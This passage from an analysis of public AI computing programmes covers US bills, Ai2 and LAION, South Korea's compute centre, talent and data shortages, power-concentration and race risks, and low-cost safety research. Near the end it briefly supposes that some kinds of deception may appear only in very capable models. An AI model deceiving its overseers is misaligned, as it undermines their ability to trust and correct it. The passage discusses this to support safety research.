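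American proposals have been more national. In July 2024 Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced a bill to give DOE $2.4 billion a year for five years for AI computing, data and models at the national laboratories. Congress did not pass it. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, with long-term government contracts for leading AI and cloud companies. The senators' plan would have left DOE in charge of the models, while under the commission's plan private labs would probably have kept doing the technical work, with the government as their main customer and possibly their supervisor.

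### Public money for open models

Governments can also pay universities and non-profits to build models that anyone can use. Tan and colleagues argue that open-source AI can't survive on volunteers and company generosity, as much open-source software has. They want public money for training and running models, accountable institutions such as universities, national laboratories and non-profits to host them, and commitments from companies on openness and safety.

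The paper answers several objections. Some people argue that companies already offer good models cheaply, and the paper replies that a company can withdraw its model whenever it likes. Others prefer regulation, and it replies that rules can restrain companies but can't give a researcher a model to work with. The paper also cites GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope in response to the charge that public technology projects are slow and wasteful. These are encouraging examples of public engineering, but no company was outspending the government on any of them at the time.

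LAION is a better precedent. This non-profit trained open models that link images or sounds to text on public supercomputers, including machines at Jülich. Tan and colleagues say that LAION's models matched or beat closed ones when they came out, and that its audio model had 14 million monthly downloads in January 2026. One of them works for both LAION and Jülich, but the download count is hard to dismiss. Public computing did let an outside group build leading models in its field, but those models needed far less computing than today's largest language models.

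The closest American test is at Ai2, the non-profit behind the OLMo models. In 2025 it won a five-year, $152 million project, with $75 million from NSF and $77 million from Nvidia. The project's new cluster came online in May 2026. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that exploratory work can take up 82% of a training effort. Private labs keep most of what they learn from that work to themselves. If Ai2 publishes its own findings, other teams can skip some of the same experiments, so public money may achieve more per dollar than private money.

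The project's budget averages about $30 million a year, while the Chinese company Z.ai spent $216 million on research computing in the year to mid-2025. The project would have to get far more out of each dollar to build comparable systems.

Ai2 also lost many of the people who knew how to use the money. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March 2026 and soon joined Microsoft with several colleagues, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers*. GeekWire later counted at least ten people who had moved, including the core of the OLMo team. Bill Hilf, who chairs Ai2's board, told GeekWire that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". Ai2's main donor had also switched from giving it an overall yearly budget to funding individual proposals. Ai2 still has the cluster, the grant and some experienced researchers,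 including one who returned after working on the OLMo team earlier.

Nobody controls an open model after its release, but funders can influence beforehand which languages it covers and which safety tests it must pass. Tan and colleagues suggest making auditor access a condition of public funding, which would give auditors much firmer access than most outside testers of private models have.

The table compares these sums with the spending of one private lab, Anthropic. Anthropic's figure includes the cost of serving customers, so the public sums would look somewhat larger if compared with its research spending alone.

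| Programme or proposal | Average per year | Share of Anthropic's spending rate, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, actual | $30 million | Under 0.1% |
| Ai2's open-model project | $30 million | Under 0.1% |
| NAIRR, as recommended | $433 million | 1% |
| Manchin–Murkowski bill | $2.4 billion | 6% |
| CERN for AI | €10–12 billion | About 30% |

### State machines that companies mostly use

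A government can get closest to the frontier by helping companies that already know how to train large models. These companies bring staff, data from their own users and income to pay for the next machine. The Solstice machine planned at Argonne could handle a training run the size of those at the frontier in 2025, and the European gigafactories would have a similar number of chips.

South Korea's experience shows how hard it can be for a government to keep control in such a deal. In 2025 the government looked for a partner to build a national AI computing centre worth more than 2.5 trillion won, or nearly $2 billion. It wanted public bodies to hold 51% of the operating company, with the right to make the private partners buy back the public shares. Nobody bid in either of two rounds. The government then cut the public stake to below 30% and dropped the buy-back condition, and a group led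 by Samsung SDS applied. The plan is for the centre to have 15,000 advanced chips by 2028.

Companies that can raise money elsewhere won't accept many conditions in return for public support. Governments have more bargaining power with smaller developers. India's subsidised chips helped the start-up Sarvam considerably, and South Korea gives GPUs to competing teams and drops the weaker ones. Such support can add new companies to the field. The finished model normally belongs to the company, so the public gets a say only if the contract sets specific terms, such as a licence for public offices or a safety test before release.

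### Are chips really the main limit?

Many people who work on public models say they lack staff and data as much as chips. The evidence on staff is strong. Stanford HAI put average pay for American computer science professors at $113,000 and total pay for AI research scientists at companies such as Meta at $335,000. The two jobs are not directly comparable, and star researchers earn far more. In 2025 the New York Times reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, who had led work on Ai2's Molmo models, about $250 million over four years, which is more than Ai2's whole five-year project will cost.

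New AI PhDs have also been moving to industry. In 2011 they were as likely to go to universities as to companies, but by 2020 nearly 70% went to companies. Stanford HAI says many leave academia partly to get access to more chips, so the shortage of chips at universities worsens their shortage of researchers. Ai2's chief executive and some of its top researchers left shortly before its new cluster opened, which suggests that chips alone won't keep people.

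Data is a problem mainly in the later stages of training. Public teams can collect web text much as companies do, although the Apertus team chose to use less of it. They have far less information about how people use models. Tan and colleagues describe how coding agents produce this information. A programmer asks for a change, rejects the first attempt, explains what is wrong and accepts the third, and the company that runs the agent may be able to learn from the whole exchange. When people run an open model on their own machines, its developers see none of this. Any feedback collected by companies that host the model stays scattered among those companies.

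Llama 3.3 outperforms Apertus with about the same amount of computing, which suggests that staffing and data matter a lot. But Llama 3.3 is itself far behind GPT-6. A public team that fixed its staffing and data would get the best model possible for its computing budget, and that budget would still be a hundredth of what the leading labs use. Too few chips is therefore the main obstacle to a public frontier model, even though staff and data are often the tighter limits on the models public teams build now.

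An institution on the scale of CERN for AI could afford all three. It would still have to pay some researchers more than ministers earn, hire them in weeks and let them cancel failed projects without a public inquiry. *Building CERN for AI* recognises this and calls for competitive pay and an unusually light bureaucracy, but the twenty or thirty governments involved would probably interfere in how it was run.

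### Power, races and secrecy

Supporters of public projects worry that a handful of companies will control a technology that everyone depends on. A public developer would give governments an alternative supplier and some expertise of their own. It could also set an example for companies. The Apertus team lost only a small share of its training text by respecting website owners' objections, which makes it harder for a company to argue that doing so is impractical.

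A national project could concentrate power further, as Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Competing companies can check one another, and the government can check all of them. If a government merged them into a single project, it would run the most powerful AI systems and supervise itself. A leader who wanted to escape elections or courts would then have fewer people to persuade.

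Under the CERN for AI plan, no single government could direct the institution, and the expert boards would publish their views. This shared control is a real safeguard, but an imperfect one, because the country that hosts the chips could seize them in a crisis. A publicly owned project also has to answer to legislators and auditors in ways that a private company does not. This accountability matters more in a country whose legislature and courts are still willing to confront the government.

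Public projects could also speed up an international race. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that an American Manhattan Project for AI would alarm China and might provoke sabotage. Hadshar and Davidson were less sure about the overall effect, since a single project would also end the race among American companies. An international project could in theory slow the race by including rival countries, but the European plan does not include China and offers most other countries only a lower tier of membership at a later stage.

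A public project can be open at the level of Apertus, but one that reached the frontier would also need secrecy, because other governments would want to steal its weights and criminals would want to misuse them. *Building CERN for AI* therefore plans for protected weights and research at several levels of security. An American project at the weapons laboratories would be even more closed. Outside researchers might then know less about the most capable public model than about commercial ones, which at least have millions of users.

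Other critics think a public lab would fail to catch up. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* predicts that a new lab would be "structurally 2–3 generations behind" unless everyone else paused. It favours an international inspectorate, modelled on the nuclear watchdog IAEA, because a research centre without enforcement powers can't change what companies do. A public lab and an inspectorate are compatible, but they compete for the same political attention, and an inspectorate would cost far less than €30 billion.

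The criticisms assume different outcomes. If a public lab stays two generations behind, it's a poor use of €30 billion, but it's unlikely to start a race or give anyone dangerous power. Those dangers come with catching up, as does the influence its supporters want. A government that backs such a project should therefore decide, before it buys the chips, who controls the weights and who can stop a training run. At that point success still looks unlikely, so nobody has much to lose by agreeing.

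### Safety research needs far fewer chips

Some of the best reasons for public computing don't depend on building frontier systems. Stella Biderman, who directs the non-profit EleutherAI, told Marketplace in *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure* that companies may not publish research that could expose them to regulation or lawsuits. She compared this with what tobacco companies knew about lung cancer. Independent researchers need their own computing to look for such problems.

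Groups like EleutherAI can do a lot with modest amounts of computing. EleutherAI helped run the *Deep Ignorance* experiments on filtering dangerous biology out of training data. Each 7-billion-weight model was trained on about 550 billion tokens, which takes $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, or about 21,000 GPU-hours at the speed of the Apertus run. The smallest grant in Horizon's early programme, 125,000 node-hours, would cover about 30 such models.

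Studying a large model that someone else has trained requires even less computing power. A model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte at 8 bits per weight, so it fits on a single Lux node, which has 2.3 terabytes of GPU memory. Researchers without such a node can use the National Deep Inference Fabric, an American service that Tan and colleagues describe. It runs open-weight models on shared machines and lets people examine and change the models' internal calculations.

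Researchers can't answer every safety question with small models, because some kinds of deception may appear only in very capable systems, and a filter that works on a model with 7 billion weights might fail on one with a trillion. The most capable models are closed, so researchers who want to study them need the company's permission more than they need chips. A government could require that access by law or make it a condition of public contracts. Publicly trained models of increasing size would also let researchers see whether a safety method weakens as models grow.

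A cluster of a thousand H100s would be far too small to build a rival to GPT-6. But if it ran without interruption for a year, it could train about 400 models the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*. Renting it for that year would cost $13 million to $26 million, less than NAIRR receives now.
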